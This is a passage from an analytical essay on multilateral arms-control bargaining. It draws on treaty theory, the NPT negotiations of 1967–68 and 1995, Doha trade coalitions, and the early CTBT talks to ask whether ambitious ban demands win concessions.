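In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) argues that the trade-off between broad membership and strict rules comes from assuming that every member must follow the same rule. Under a single rule, admitting a reluctant state means weakening the rule for everyone. If a treaty can set a separate limit for each member, the reluctant state can accept a mild limit while the others keep strict ones.

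His numerical example has five states that pollute. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit and a reluctant fifth would emit 2, making 6 in all. When all five bargain over individual limits, the total falls to about 2.2, although the fifth state still emits 1.34. If the other four exclude the fifth state, the total is about 3.5. Including it also leads three of the others to accept stricter limits, because its cut gives them a reason to offer more in return.

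By Gilligan's argument, the eight enthusiastic states in the invented example above could adopt a full ban within the same treaty that commits the four possessors to halving their stocks. The treaty would still remove 200 weapons, and the eight would not have to accept a weaker rule.

This reply has two limits. First, Gilligan assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it, so none can stay out and enjoy the others' restraint. He acknowledges that real treaties rarely work this way, and in his example the largest polluter would be better off outside the treaty while the others cut. Second, the largest polluter receives the mildest limit because it loses least if talks fail, and many sponsors of a nuclear ban object to that kind of bargain. In the 2016 working group, supporters of a full convention wanted it to be non-discriminatory, with the same obligations for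 everyone. A ban that requires every state to have zero weapons is a single rule, so Gilligan's argument does not free it from the trade-off. His argument does weaken the sceptics' claim that states which want a strict rule for themselves must give it up to keep the possessors in.

### The building-blocks programme

In the 2010s umbrella states offered their own plan for nuclear disarmament. A summary by the Basel Peace Office, a Swiss-based disarmament group, lists twelve governments behind the first version, presented at an earlier UN working group. Ten relied on American nuclear protection. Twenty states signed the next version, *Building blocks for a world without nuclear weapons* (2014), and submitted it to an NPT preparatory meeting. They warned that there would be "no quick fixes" and that dividing the international community would delay disarmament. Twenty-three states submitted a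 revision, *A progressive approach to a world free of nuclear weapons* (2016).

The older step-by-step approach suggested that measures had to follow a fixed order. Sponsors of the building blocks proposed working on many measures at once, whether by treaty, between two governments or by one government alone. The measures included bringing the CTBT into force, a treaty on fissile material, further American and Russian reductions, and a smaller role for nuclear weapons in military doctrine. These would lead to a "minimization point" at which very few warheads remained and inspectors could reliably check them. States would negotiate a convention to abolish the rest only after reaching that point. *On Builders and Blockers*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), objects that the blocks seem to be the old steps under a new name.

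The sponsors also became more alike as the campaign for a ban grew. Sweden and Colombia, neither of which then had a nuclear ally, signed the 2014 paper but not the 2016 one. Colombia later signed the nuclear ban. By 2016 all the sponsors except Finland and Georgia were umbrella states.

### Which blocks states have laid

| Proposed block | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| CTBT in force | Not in force; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
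| Treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | No treaty |
| Successor to New START | New START expired in February 2026 with no successor in place |
| Smaller arsenals | The United States and Russia have dismantled old warheads; China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2014 |
| Smaller role for nuclear weapons in doctrine | Finland and Sweden have joined NATO; in 2025 Poland's president asked the United States to station nuclear weapons there |
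| New nuclear-weapon-free zones | None since Africa's took effect in July 2009 |
| Better protection of nuclear material | Stricter rules took effect in May 2016 |

The clearest success on this list is in securing nuclear material, which required no possessor to give up a warhead, as one would expect from Underdal's law. Finland, Sweden and Poland had all sponsored the building blocks, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made each of them want more nuclear protection.

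The forum that umbrella states preferred has not done well either. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, as those of 2015 and 2022 had over other regional disputes. Khotcholava (2026) reported that members still disagreed about disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy six months later.

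The fact that the world became more dangerous does not show that modest demands work better. Umbrella states can fairly say that no plan would have survived it, but the ban's sponsors can say the same about their treaty. The ban also does not explain why the building blocks failed. By 2016 the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body responsible for negotiating the fissile material treaty, had gone two decades without carrying out negotiations under an agreed programme, and Pakistan had been blocking the treaty there since 2009. The states that asked for less faced the same nuclear-armed states and obtained very little disarmament.

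Hovi and Sprinz make one argument for small steps that this record does not refute. Where a body decides by consensus, a rule that is hard to adopt is also hard to repeal, because any one supporter can block the change. A modest limit can therefore last after broad support for it has faded. Arms treaties often lack this protection, since members can usually withdraw and some treaties, such as New START, expire on a set date.

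The umbrella states did keep their alliances. None of them lost an American guarantee over disarmament policy, as New Zealand had in 1986. Keeping that guarantee may have mattered more to Poland or Japan than any of the blocks, and it is a better reason for their caution than the claim that patience would bring the possessors to disarm.

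## The view that the result depends on fallback, forum and willingness to trade

Campaigners for bans and their critics disagree about whether opening with a demand for a ban helps, but many people who study bargaining think it matters much less than either side believes. In their view, the demand is only as strong as the position of the state making it, so the same demand can win a concession at one conference and nothing at the next.

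The idea comes from research on business deals and labour disputes. In *Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations*, the political scientist John Odell (2010) describes its core proposition that a party's perceived fallback sets the worst deal it will accept. Odell adds that perceived fallbacks are a better guide to behaviour and results than a state's power or size. This is encouraging for middle powers, because a state can sometimes improve its fallback much faster than it can strengthen its army.

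### Dividing 100 points

Suppose a great power and a middle power are dividing 100 points, the total value of a deal to both. If the talks fail, the great power still has 60 and the middle power has 20. Neither will accept less, so they are bargaining over the remaining 20, and any deal must give the middle power between 20 and 40. If they split the 20 evenly, the middle power ends up with 30.

The middle power could improve on this in two ways. It could build an arrangement with other states that works without the great power, as Canada did with landmines, and so raise its own fallback to 35. Or it could help stigmatize the weapon enough to make keeping it less attractive, which might lower the great power's fallback to 50. If its demand for a ban changes neither fallback, it still gets 30.

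| What the demand changes | Middle power's fallback | Great power's fallback | Left to share | Middle power gets | Great power gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the opening speech | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| A coalition raises the middle power's fallback | 35 | 60 | 5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Stigma lowers the great power's fallback | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Both | 35 | 50 | 15 | 42.5 | 57.5 |

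With an even split, the middle power gets 50 plus half the result of subtracting the great power's fallback from its own. Adding a point to its own fallback is therefore worth the same as taking a point off the great power's, but the two methods carry different risks. Raising its own fallback to 35 guarantees the middle power at least 35, but shrinks the range of possible deals to five points, so the talks can easily fail. Using stigma to lower the great power's fallback widens the range to 30 points, but the middle power still has only 20 if there is no deal.

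The even split is an assumption. John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem gives the same result if both sides value every point equally, but real negotiators may divide the 20 differently. The experiments on first offers suggest that an ambitious opening often wins more than half of what there is to share. On the original numbers, though, even a perfect opening could not get the middle power more than 40, so the full ban, which would give it close to 100, is not a possible deal.

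The example also assumes that there are only two parties, that they will keep their promises, that the total is fixed, and that each knows the other's fallback. The last assumption often fails. Odell reports experiments in which people assigned to one side of a dispute overestimated how well they would do without a deal. Suppose the true fallbacks are 35 and 60, and each side overrates its own by three. They will act as if the fallbacks were 38 and 63, which add up to 101, and walk away from a deal that would have been better for both. With the original fallbacks of 20 and 60, the same mistake would not have prevented a deal.

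If the fallbacks really add up to more than 100, no deal can satisfy both sides. If the coalition does so well that the middle power's fallback reaches 45 while the great power's stays at 60, the talks fail and the middle power gets 45, more than it gets in any row of the table. A collapsed conference is therefore poor evidence that the sponsors of a ban bargained badly. But the talks also fail if the middle power's fallback stays at 20 and the great power's rises to 85, perhaps because a war has made the weapon seem indispensable, and then the middle power gets only 20. Sponsors of a ban on possession are usually closer to this second case.

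### Claiming and trading

Odell places negotiating strategies on a scale from distributive to integrative, with mixed strategies in between. A negotiator using a purely distributive strategy tries to take as much as possible from the other side and resists its claims. One using an integrative strategy looks for arrangements that leave both sides better off, for example by adding subjects that both want to discuss or searching for solutions that neither proposed at the start. Odell stresses that integrative bargaining doesn't mean giving way without compensation. A government that opens with a total ban and later offers an exemption in return for inspections is using a mixed strategy.

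Trading can be worth more than either method in the table. If the two sides find an exchange that raises the total from 100 to 120, 40 points remain after the original fallbacks, and the middle power gets 40. The exchange could also make agreement possible in talks that would otherwise fail. For example, fallbacks of 45 and 60 add up to 105, which rules out a deal worth 100 but not one worth 120.

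Some subjects offer less to trade. Odell cites research on American labour disputes that found negotiators cooperate less over sums of money, where one side's gain is the other's loss, than over rules about future rights. A later study of trade talks in the 1970s similarly found less cooperation over tariff rates than over new trade rules. Warhead numbers look more like tariff rates. Odell also reports that negotiators told to minimise their losses make more threats and reach fewer agreements than those with identical interests told to maximise their gains. A ban on possession requires a weapon's owner to accept a loss, so its sponsors may have to offer something the owner can count as a gain, such as security guarantees.

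A good fallback can make a coalition less willing to trade. In work on the World Trade Organization (WTO), Odell proposed that negotiators press their demands harder when their outside options improve and become more willing to trade when those options worsen. He found evidence that such shifts are common and probably critical to breaking deadlocks. The 2011 rejection of the CCW's weaker cluster munition protocol fits this pattern.

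### Two coalitions at Doha

The best evidence that strategy matters comes from trade negotiations. In November 2001 the WTO's member governments met in Doha, Qatar, where two coalitions of developing countries made demands of the United States, the European Union and other rich economies. The coalitions faced the same opponents under the same consensus rule, and India belonged to both. Both had to decide how far to press a demand that stronger states disliked, though neither wanted a ban.

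The Like-Minded Group had taken a hard line since 1998. *The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition*, a chapter by Odell and Amrita Narlikar (Odell, 2006), describes the group's detailed proposals to move benefits from rich countries to poor ones. The group would allow the rich countries no gain in return until they had granted its demands. Despite years of well-organised work in Geneva, it came out of Doha with a major loss and relatively small gains, especially on the issue it cared about most. It did help to delay a second outcome that it regarded as a serious loss.

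The other coalition wanted easier access to medicines. The WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires members to protect patents. It also lets a government license a local firm to copy a patented drug without the patent owner's permission, provided the government meets certain conditions, including adequate payment to the owner. Developing countries, several of them facing AIDS epidemics, feared that rich governments would punish them for using this right. They presented the issue as one of public health instead of trade, and at Doha the ministers declared that TRIPS "can and should" be interpreted in a way that supports members' right to protect health. *Reframing the issue* (Odell and Sell, 2006) calls these gains significant and unexpected, given careful opposition from large companies and their home governments.

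Odell and Narlikar point to strategy as a possible reason for the difference. The medicines coalition mostly made claims but did some trading, while the Like-Minded Group refused to trade until it had received concessions. This difference in strategy may also help explain why, as Odell notes in his 2010 review, the medicines coalition held together and the Like-Minded Group fragmented. Under a consensus rule, a coalition's main leverage is its threat to block, and outsiders are more likely to believe the threat if its members want the same thing and include states powerful enough to block alone. The Like-Minded Group had a long list of demands, and its members probably did not all care about the same ones, which would have made it easier for the rich countries to satisfy them separately.

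Reframing may also have weakened the other side's fallback. A government can block a text on patents to defend its industries, but blocking a text on medicines during an epidemic is harder to explain to voters. In October 2001, after anthrax attacks in the United States, the American health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic, which made it harder for Washington to object a month later to other governments claiming the same right.

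Two cases are weak evidence, however, and these two differ in more than willingness to trade. The medicines coalition asked ministers to confirm an existing right on a single subject, while the Like-Minded Group asked for changes that would have cost the rich countries more. The difference in results might therefore come mostly from the size of the request rather than the willingness to trade, as a supporter of modest demands would argue. Odell and Narlikar present their chapter as a single case that might suggest a hypothesis for others to test. Odell acknowledged in a later review that researchers have studied few such hypotheses in more than a handful of cases.

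The result also depends on how it is measured. Odell explains in the *Introduction* to the book containing both chapters that it judges gains mainly against the position before the talks, and counts the terms of agreements, not what happened afterwards. The medicines coalition does well on this measure because it won a text, but the effects on the supply of drugs were smaller. In 2003 the WTO created a special procedure for countries that cannot make their own medicines, and governments used it for only one licence in its first six years. When India and South Africa asked the WTO in 2020 to waive intellectual property rules on COVID-19 products, they had an even stronger public health argument. In 2022 they got a much narrower decision on vaccine patents, so presenting a demand as a health issue was evidently not enough by itself.

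### Commitments at home

A government can also strengthen its position by making it hard for itself to back down. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international talks as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with parties, ministries and interest groups at another. An agreement has to be acceptable at both. Putnam calls the set of agreements that a leader could get approved at home the "win-set", where approval may mean a vote in parliament or the consent of groups such as the army or trade unions.

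A small win-set can be an advantage, because a negotiator can say that an offer would never pass at home, but it can also make agreement impossible. In the example of the 100 points, suppose the great power will concede up to 40 and the middle power's fallback is 20. If the middle power's parliament will reject any deal worth less than 38, the middle power gets at least 38. If parliament insists on 45, there is no deal and the middle power gets only 20. Unlike a commitment to reject lower offers, a coalition that raises the fallback to 45 leaves its members with 45 if the talks collapse.

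The threat is credible when the other side can see the constraint and believes the negotiator cannot remove it. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, American officials repeatedly warned Panama that at least 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. Putnam notes that a dictatorship has more difficulty making this argument, since everyone assumes it can do as it likes. A popular prime minister with a large majority who has called for a ban in speeches has the same problem, because foreign negotiators will expect the prime minister to be able to drop it. A law is harder to drop. After New Zealand wrote its nuclear-free policy into statute in 1987, no minister could quietly let an American ship in.

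The disadvantage is that governments usually build such commitments by rallying the public, and the effect can be hard to reverse. Putnam warns that this may prevent them from getting a compromise approved later. Political campaigns also bring in people who lose little if the talks fail and so have less reason to accept a partial result. Demanding a ban makes the problem worse because zero is an obvious number. Putnam borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling the idea that "prominent" solutions, such as an even split, are easier to justify at home. A government that has promised zero and returns with a limit of several hundred has to explain that figure. It will do better if it can find another clear line, like the one in the 1995 laser protocol.

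Putnam's theory also suggests when a demand might change the possessor's position. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to lift controls on oil prices. Each government was under foreign pressure to do something that a powerful minority of its own officials and politicians already wanted. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the policy but acted reluctant and let others push him into it. A demand for a ban might work similarly on a possessor whose ministries disagree about the weapon, and might have little effect where they are united. Putnam thinks foreign pressure is more likely to persuade people in countries with close relations, and probably does so more often in economic talks than in military ones. Britain's change of position on cluster munitions in 2008 fits the point about close relations, since much of the pressure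 came from friends.

### What has to stand behind the demand

Explaining results by fallbacks can be circular. Nobody can observe a fallback directly, so an analyst can always decide afterwards that a state that got nothing must have had a weak one. The theory is useful only if someone can check its conditions before the talks end, which seems possible for four of them.

The first condition is that the possessors need the sponsor's signature, meaning that they would lose something they want if the sponsor stayed out. Both coalitions at Doha met this condition. The WTO's previous ministerial meeting, in Seattle in 1999, had collapsed, and the United States and the European Union needed everyone's consent to launch the new round of trade talks they wanted. A government that calls for a pause on frontier AI has to ask whether the possessors need its signature in the same way.

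The second condition is a forum in which the states that possess the technology have no veto, such as the Oslo conference on landmines. The medicines coalition won at Doha under a consensus rule, but its opponents there wanted an agreed text. The first two conditions can also conflict, because sponsors who move to a forum without a veto often leave behind the states whose agreement they most need.

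The third is a credible alternative, something the sponsors can do without the possessors and would prefer to a bad deal, such as a treaty among themselves or a joint refusal to buy or supply something. The possessors have to believe that the coalition will carry it out and will not break up when they offer some members a better deal.

The last condition is a smaller demand held in reserve, which the sponsors are willing to accept and can get approved at home. The Like-Minded Group met the first condition, since its consent was needed at Doha, but it would not trade. If the possessors know from the start that the sponsors will settle for less, they can refuse the ban and wait, as the cautious government does in Hovi and Sprinz's example of voting on the strong treaty first. But if the sponsors never prepare their own supporters for a smaller deal, they may be unable to accept one when it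 is offered.

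## What non-nuclear states won in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The talks that produced the NPT are the clearest test of whether making a large demand can win a smaller, binding commitment, because the nuclear powers depended on other states' signatures. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree between themselves not to give away warheads, but they needed states such as West Germany, India and Sweden to promise not to build their own. The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a formerly secret official history, records a December 1967 exchange between the chief American negotiator, William Foster, and his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin. Foster said the two of them could well agree on a perfect treaty, but "it was essential to obtain the concurrence of others".

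### From Ireland's resolution to the superpowers' draft

Ireland took the idea to the United Nations in a series of resolutions. In 1960 the United States and most of its NATO allies voted against one of them, partly because Washington feared that a treaty would interfere with its nuclear arrangements in Europe. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved another, which called for a treaty in which nuclear states would not pass on control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire them. The resolution set no limit on existing arsenals.

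The superpowers then set up a disarmament committee in Geneva, with themselves as joint chairmen. It had five members from each alliance, though France never took its seat, and eight non-aligned members: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. For years the two chairmen argued mainly about whether West Germany could share in a NATO nuclear force.

The eight used those years to widen the talks to include disarmament. In a joint memorandum of September 1965 they said that measures against the spread of nuclear weapons should be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and to reduce and eliminate stocks. The word "or" accommodated a disagreement, since India wanted the steps in the treaty itself and others would accept them later. That November the eight won a resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966),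 better known as Resolution 2028. It called for an "acceptable balance" between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states and described the treaty as a step towards disarmament. This gave delegates a standard that both superpowers had accepted, though the resolution did not define the balance.

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty. The drafts banned the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons but mentioned disarmament only as an intention in the preamble. The treaty would last indefinitely, with a single review conference after five years. The article on inspections was blank because the two governments had not yet agreed on it.

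### How Mexico's proposal became Article VI

India's ambassador, V. C. Trivedi, wanted every party to stop making nuclear weapons, including those that already had them. His proposal came closest in the talks to a ban-first demand, although it would have left existing stocks in place. Burma asked for a test ban, a halt to weapons production, a freeze on missiles and bombers, and the eventual destruction of all stockpiles. Sweden's Alva Myrdal favoured combining the NPT with a test ban and an end to the production of fissile material, but saw little chance of getting all three.

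Mexico asked for less, and its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, explained why in a speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967). He said that insisting on specific disarmament measures would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence of a non-proliferation treaty". He argued that the nuclear powers could not promise to reach agreements with one another, but could promise to try. Castañeda admitted that this would be an "imperfect obligation", with no sanctions behind it, but thought it would be worth more than a statement of intention.

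Mexico's draft obliged each nuclear-weapon state to negotiate in good faith, "with all speed and perseverance", to reach agreements on banning all tests, ending weapons production, and eliminating stockpiles and delivery vehicles. The American delegation reported wide support for a disarmament article but did not want it to list specific measures. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Atomic Energy Commission now opposed a test ban. Roshchin also preferred to name no specific measures, so the list was dropped.

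The treaty's disarmament article lost Mexico's phrase about arriving at agreements because of a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States wanted the article to refer to "verifiable" agreements, and the Soviet Union refused. The Americans said they could drop that word only if the reference to agreements went too, and the two sides settled on a duty to negotiate on "effective measures". The American redraft also placed the duty on every party to the treaty instead of on the nuclear powers alone.

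Sweden recovered a little of this in February 1968. It proposed that the arms race should end "at an early date", and that the article should name nuclear disarmament separately, so that nobody could postpone it until the whole world disarmed. American officials welcomed the "moderation and reasonableness" of the Swedish amendments (U.S. Department of State 2018, part 2). The Soviet Union accepted them in March, and with small changes the amended text became Article VI.

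### Demands and results

| Subject | Draft of August 1967 | What states asked for | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | An intention in the preamble | India: all states stop making nuclear weapons. Brazil, Burma, Romania: firmer duties. Mexico: talks on listed measures | Article VI: every party must negotiate in good faith; no list, deadline or penalty |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to develop it and to take part in exchanges of information | Mexico, Nigeria: a duty on advanced states to help | Article IV: states able to help must cooperate in doing so |
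| Peaceful nuclear explosions | A promise in the preamble to share the benefits | Brazil: the right to build its own devices. Mexico: access through an international body | Article V: access through an international body or a bilateral deal |
| Regional nuclear-free zones | Mentioned in the preamble | Mexico: an article | Article VII |
| Review | One conference | Italy, Japan, Romania: one every five years. Britain: cover the preamble too | One every five years if a majority asks, covering the preamble |
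| Duration | Unlimited | Italy: 15 years. Spain: 20 years | 25 years, then a majority decides |
| Inspections | Blank | India, Burma: inspect every party | Inspect non-nuclear states only |
| Protection from nuclear attack | None | Nigeria, Egypt, Romania: a guarantee in the treaty | None; a separate Security Council resolution |

States without nuclear weapons changed most of the articles that the superpowers considered negotiable. They won mostly benefits, procedural changes and a promise about future conduct, but almost no restrictions on nuclear arsenals or on the nuclear powers' freedom to use them.

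Not all the gains lasted. Mexico's representative at the United Nations thought the change to Article V might be the most important of the late changes. The article promised states a share in the benefits of nuclear explosions for projects such as digging canals. No state ever received such a service under the article, and the CTBT would prohibit one. The treaty's 25-year term, which had seemed a technical matter, turned out to be more valuable.

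Italy and West Germany, not the non-aligned states, won the treaty's 25-year term. Italy told Washington that a permanent promise by non-nuclear countries would imply that they ranked below the nuclear powers, and West Germany shared its worry about duration. The United States proposed letting each party leave after 25 years. The Soviet Union accepted the number but deleted the individual right to leave, so that a majority would decide for everyone. President Johnson later joked that the Germans "had practically written the Treaty", according to *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. The superpowers tried hardest to accommodate allies that could build a bomb.

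### Votes as something to trade

The superpowers also faced a deadline. Non-nuclear states had planned their own conference for March 1968, and the two governments supported it only after its organisers agreed to wait until August. The superpowers then wanted their treaty signed before the conference met. American officials thought the risks of the conference helped persuade Moscow to submit a complete draft in January 1968.

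The last round took place at the General Assembly that spring. Alfonso García Robles, who represented Mexico, told both superpowers when he arrived that his government would vote for the treaty even if they changed nothing. In bargaining theory this would be a mistake, since he gave up his threat before making his requests. The Latin American group still gave the superpowers six proposals on 16 May. Two weeks later the superpowers accepted two almost word for word and three in part, as García Robles reported to his government in *Report of the Representative of Mexico* (1968).

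Mexico could offer other governments' votes as well as its own. Thirteen Latin American states co-sponsored the revised resolution, and García Robles estimated that the changes brought at least 20 more votes than the superpowers had expected. His estimate may be too high, since he was reporting on his own success. But the National Security Archive describes American efforts to prevent the Mexican amendments as partly unsuccessful, which suggests that Washington would not have made these changes on its own. On 12 June the Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

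### India refuses, Mexico and Sweden settle

India wanted more than the other non-nuclear states and had a stronger reason. China had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and a thermonuclear weapon in June 1967, and the treaty would have bound India but not China. India asked for a credible guarantee against nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union offered only to seek action in the Security Council, where each had a veto.

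American officials decided that the treaty could go ahead without India's signature. In December 1967 Henry Owen, head of the State Department's planning staff, warned that meeting India's objections might take as long as meeting Germany's had, and said that an Indian refusal would not be fatal. Foster agreed that the treaty should not wait. The same thinking shaped the rule on entry into force. Italy had suggested requiring ratification by the ten countries with the largest civil nuclear programmes. The United States refused because this would have given a veto to states whose ratification was doubtful, including India. The final text required ratification by the three sponsoring nuclear powers and any forty other states.

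In February 1968 Washington tried to persuade India to sign, arguing that Article VI supplied the balance India had insisted on. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no advantage in the treaty, and on 18 April a cabinet committee decided against signing. The American embassy attributed the decision entirely to domestic politics, though India's ambassador had been raising India's objections in Geneva for years. India kept its freedom to build a nuclear weapon, and later built one, but its refusal did not change the text or delay the treaty.

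Sweden also gave something up by signing, because its scientists had spent years on research towards a bomb. When Sweden voted for the treaty in June 1968, its delegate said that the vote did not commit the government to sign and that Sweden hoped for faster progress on disarmament. It signed in August and ratified in January 1970. García Robles had advised Mexico not to sign unless the Soviet Union promised in a protocol not to use nuclear weapons against members of Latin America's nuclear-free zone. Mexico signed in July anyway, and the Soviet Union did not sign the protocol until 1978. Neither country used its signature to win a further concession, although they could not have been sure of getting one, because the superpowers had already secured the vote they wanted.

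### The second chance in 1995

The treaty's 25-year term ran out in 1995. Under Article X, a majority could make the treaty permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods. After a single short extension, it would have expired. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, 175 of the 178 members met in New York that April. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states wanted a permanent treaty, as did their European allies and many non-aligned states. China seemed equally willing to accept a long extension.

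Indonesia and ten other states proposed extending the treaty for rolling 25-year periods, with a new decision at the end of each. This would have preserved the threat that the treaty might end. Several non-aligned governments also wanted a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, and Mexico wanted to link a permanent extension to steps such as a test ban.

Canada collected signatures for a plain permanent extension of the treaty. The proposal eventually had more than 100 sponsors, well above the 90 votes needed for a majority. The nuclear powers therefore had a much better fallback than in 1968, because they could win a vote. But winning that way would have left dozens of states resentful of a treaty they were supposed to obey.

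South Africa, which had dismantled its six nuclear bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, supported making the treaty permanent but proposed a set of principles for judging progress and a stronger review process. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, built a package on that proposal, and members adopted it without a vote on 11 May 1995. The package made the treaty permanent. In return, non-nuclear states got preparatory meetings in most years, a review conference every five years without a majority having to request it, and a list of goals: a test-ban treaty by 1996, immediate talks on fissile material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

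The extension was legally binding, while the goals were political promises. Four days after the decision China tested a nuclear weapon, and France resumed testing in September. States finished negotiating the test ban in 1996. The ban was the only one of the three goals with a deadline, and the only one the nuclear powers clearly met.

Critics think that non-nuclear states gave up their best leverage for promises that nobody could enforce. If the treaty had been extended for rolling periods, the nuclear powers would have had to defend their record again in 2020. But a threat to let the NPT lapse would have been hard to believe, because most members had joined to keep their neighbours from getting the bomb, and many would have lost more than the nuclear powers if the treaty had ended. Canada's list of sponsors shows that most members did not want to make the threat at all.

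### The thirteen steps and after

In June 1998 eight governments formed the New Agenda Coalition to press for disarmament. Four of them (Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and Sweden) had sat among the non-aligned members in Geneva. The others were Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa and Slovenia, which soon dropped out. At the 2000 review conference the remaining seven negotiated directly with the five nuclear-weapon states.

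The coalition asked the five for an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. It also asked them to speed up negotiations over the next five years, but dropped that request to get the undertaking. The undertaking became one of 13 practical steps that the whole conference adopted. The other steps included bringing the test ban into force, agreeing on a fissile material treaty within five years, carrying out the START II arms reduction treaty and preserving the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

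By June 2002 the United States had left the missile defence treaty, and START II had been abandoned. At the 2005 review conference, the United States would not reaffirm the earlier commitments, and the conference ended without agreement on substance. In 2010 members agreed on a 64-point plan that renewed the undertaking, but no conference since has agreed on a final document.

The 2026 review conference deadlocked over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the eight-page draft forward and called a third failure in a row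 "disastrous for this regime". Other disputes remained, but the one over Iran's obligations was enough to stop the conference from adopting anything about the obligations of the five nuclear powers. The rules of these conferences allow a vote, but members have preferred consensus, which now works against the states that want new promises. Those states' frustration helped produce the nuclear ban treaty.

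### What Article VI has been worth

Delegates disagreed about the value of these concessions from the beginning. In Geneva, one speaker recorded by the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1968) welcomed a draft that had changed largely because of proposals made in the committee. A French memorandum from the same year, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, called the concessions "more apparent than real" and a pretext that let delegations under heavy pressure vote yes. France had its own reasons to belittle a treaty it would not sign, but the drafting history partly supports its view.

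Supporters of Article VI can cite a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice said unanimously that states must both pursue nuclear disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion. This was a generous reading, since the superpowers had removed the words about arriving at agreements from the clause. The duty to disarm has also not been enforceable. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought cases over it in 2014, but the court dismissed them in 2016 without ruling on the substance.

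It is unclear how much Article VI, the promise to negotiate on disarmament, changed the nuclear powers' conduct. On the day the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the superpowers would discuss limits on their missiles, and later arms treaties cite Article VI in their preambles. But Johnson had proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers in January 1964, more than three years before Mexico drafted its article. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, about 70,000 in 1986 and about 12,000 now, and the end of the Cold War explains that fall better than Article VI does. The treaty changed the conduct of non-nuclear states far more. Sweden's promise not to build a bomb took effect at once and came with inspections, while the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate had no deadline or inspections.

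The bargain improved the standing of those who made it. Mexico and Sweden remained leading voices on disarmament for decades, and García Robles and Myrdal shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982. Whether they owed part of their success to India is less certain. The strongest evidence comes from November 1967, when Foster urged Roshchin to accept Britain's amendment on review conferences, saying that many delegations would take it in place of the specific disarmament measures that both superpowers opposed. Moscow accepted the amendment the following March. Demands that neither superpower would consider had made a smaller one easier to accept, and the states that gained were those willing to settle for it.

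## What happened to India after it held out in the test-ban talks

India refused to sign the NPT in 1968 but could not change or stop it. When it refused to sign the CTBT in 1996, the final text gave it the power to keep the treaty from taking effect. No other state in the nuclear record made as large a demand and held to it until the end.

### From Nehru's appeal to the Geneva talks

On 1 March 1954 an American thermonuclear test in the Pacific exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban in 1958, but they could not agree on inspections. According to Mistry's *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998), Washington reduced its demand from about 20 inspections a year to seven, but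 Moscow would not accept more than three. In 1963 the three governments settled for a partial ban that still allowed underground tests.

Non-aligned states spent the next three decades asking for a ban on underground tests as well. The partial ban let a third of its members force a conference on amending it, and six states, including Indonesia and Mexico, used that rule to propose the extension. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the test-ban talks, describes the conference, which met in January 1991. The American and British governments could each veto an amendment and made clear that they would. The conference could only vote, 74 to 2 with 19 abstentions, to leave open the possibility of meeting again.

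Pressure at home did more to bring the nuclear powers into negotiations. A protest movement in Kazakhstan forced the Soviet Union to cancel tests there, and Moscow suspended testing in October 1991. France did the same in April 1992, soon after its Green Party had done well in regional elections. That autumn the US Congress attached a moratorium to a spending bill that President George H. W. Bush wanted for other reasons. Johnson coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign until 1992 and may give campaigners too much credit, but Congress did impose the moratorium even though Bush opposed a test ban.

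### India's condition

Negotiations opened in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, which then had 38 members, any of which could block a decision. India initially supported a treaty. It wanted a permanent ban on all nuclear explosions, and its delegates called disarmament important without making it a condition. India also wanted the treaty to take effect only after certain "key" countries had ratified it, which Mistry reads as a sign that India expected to join.

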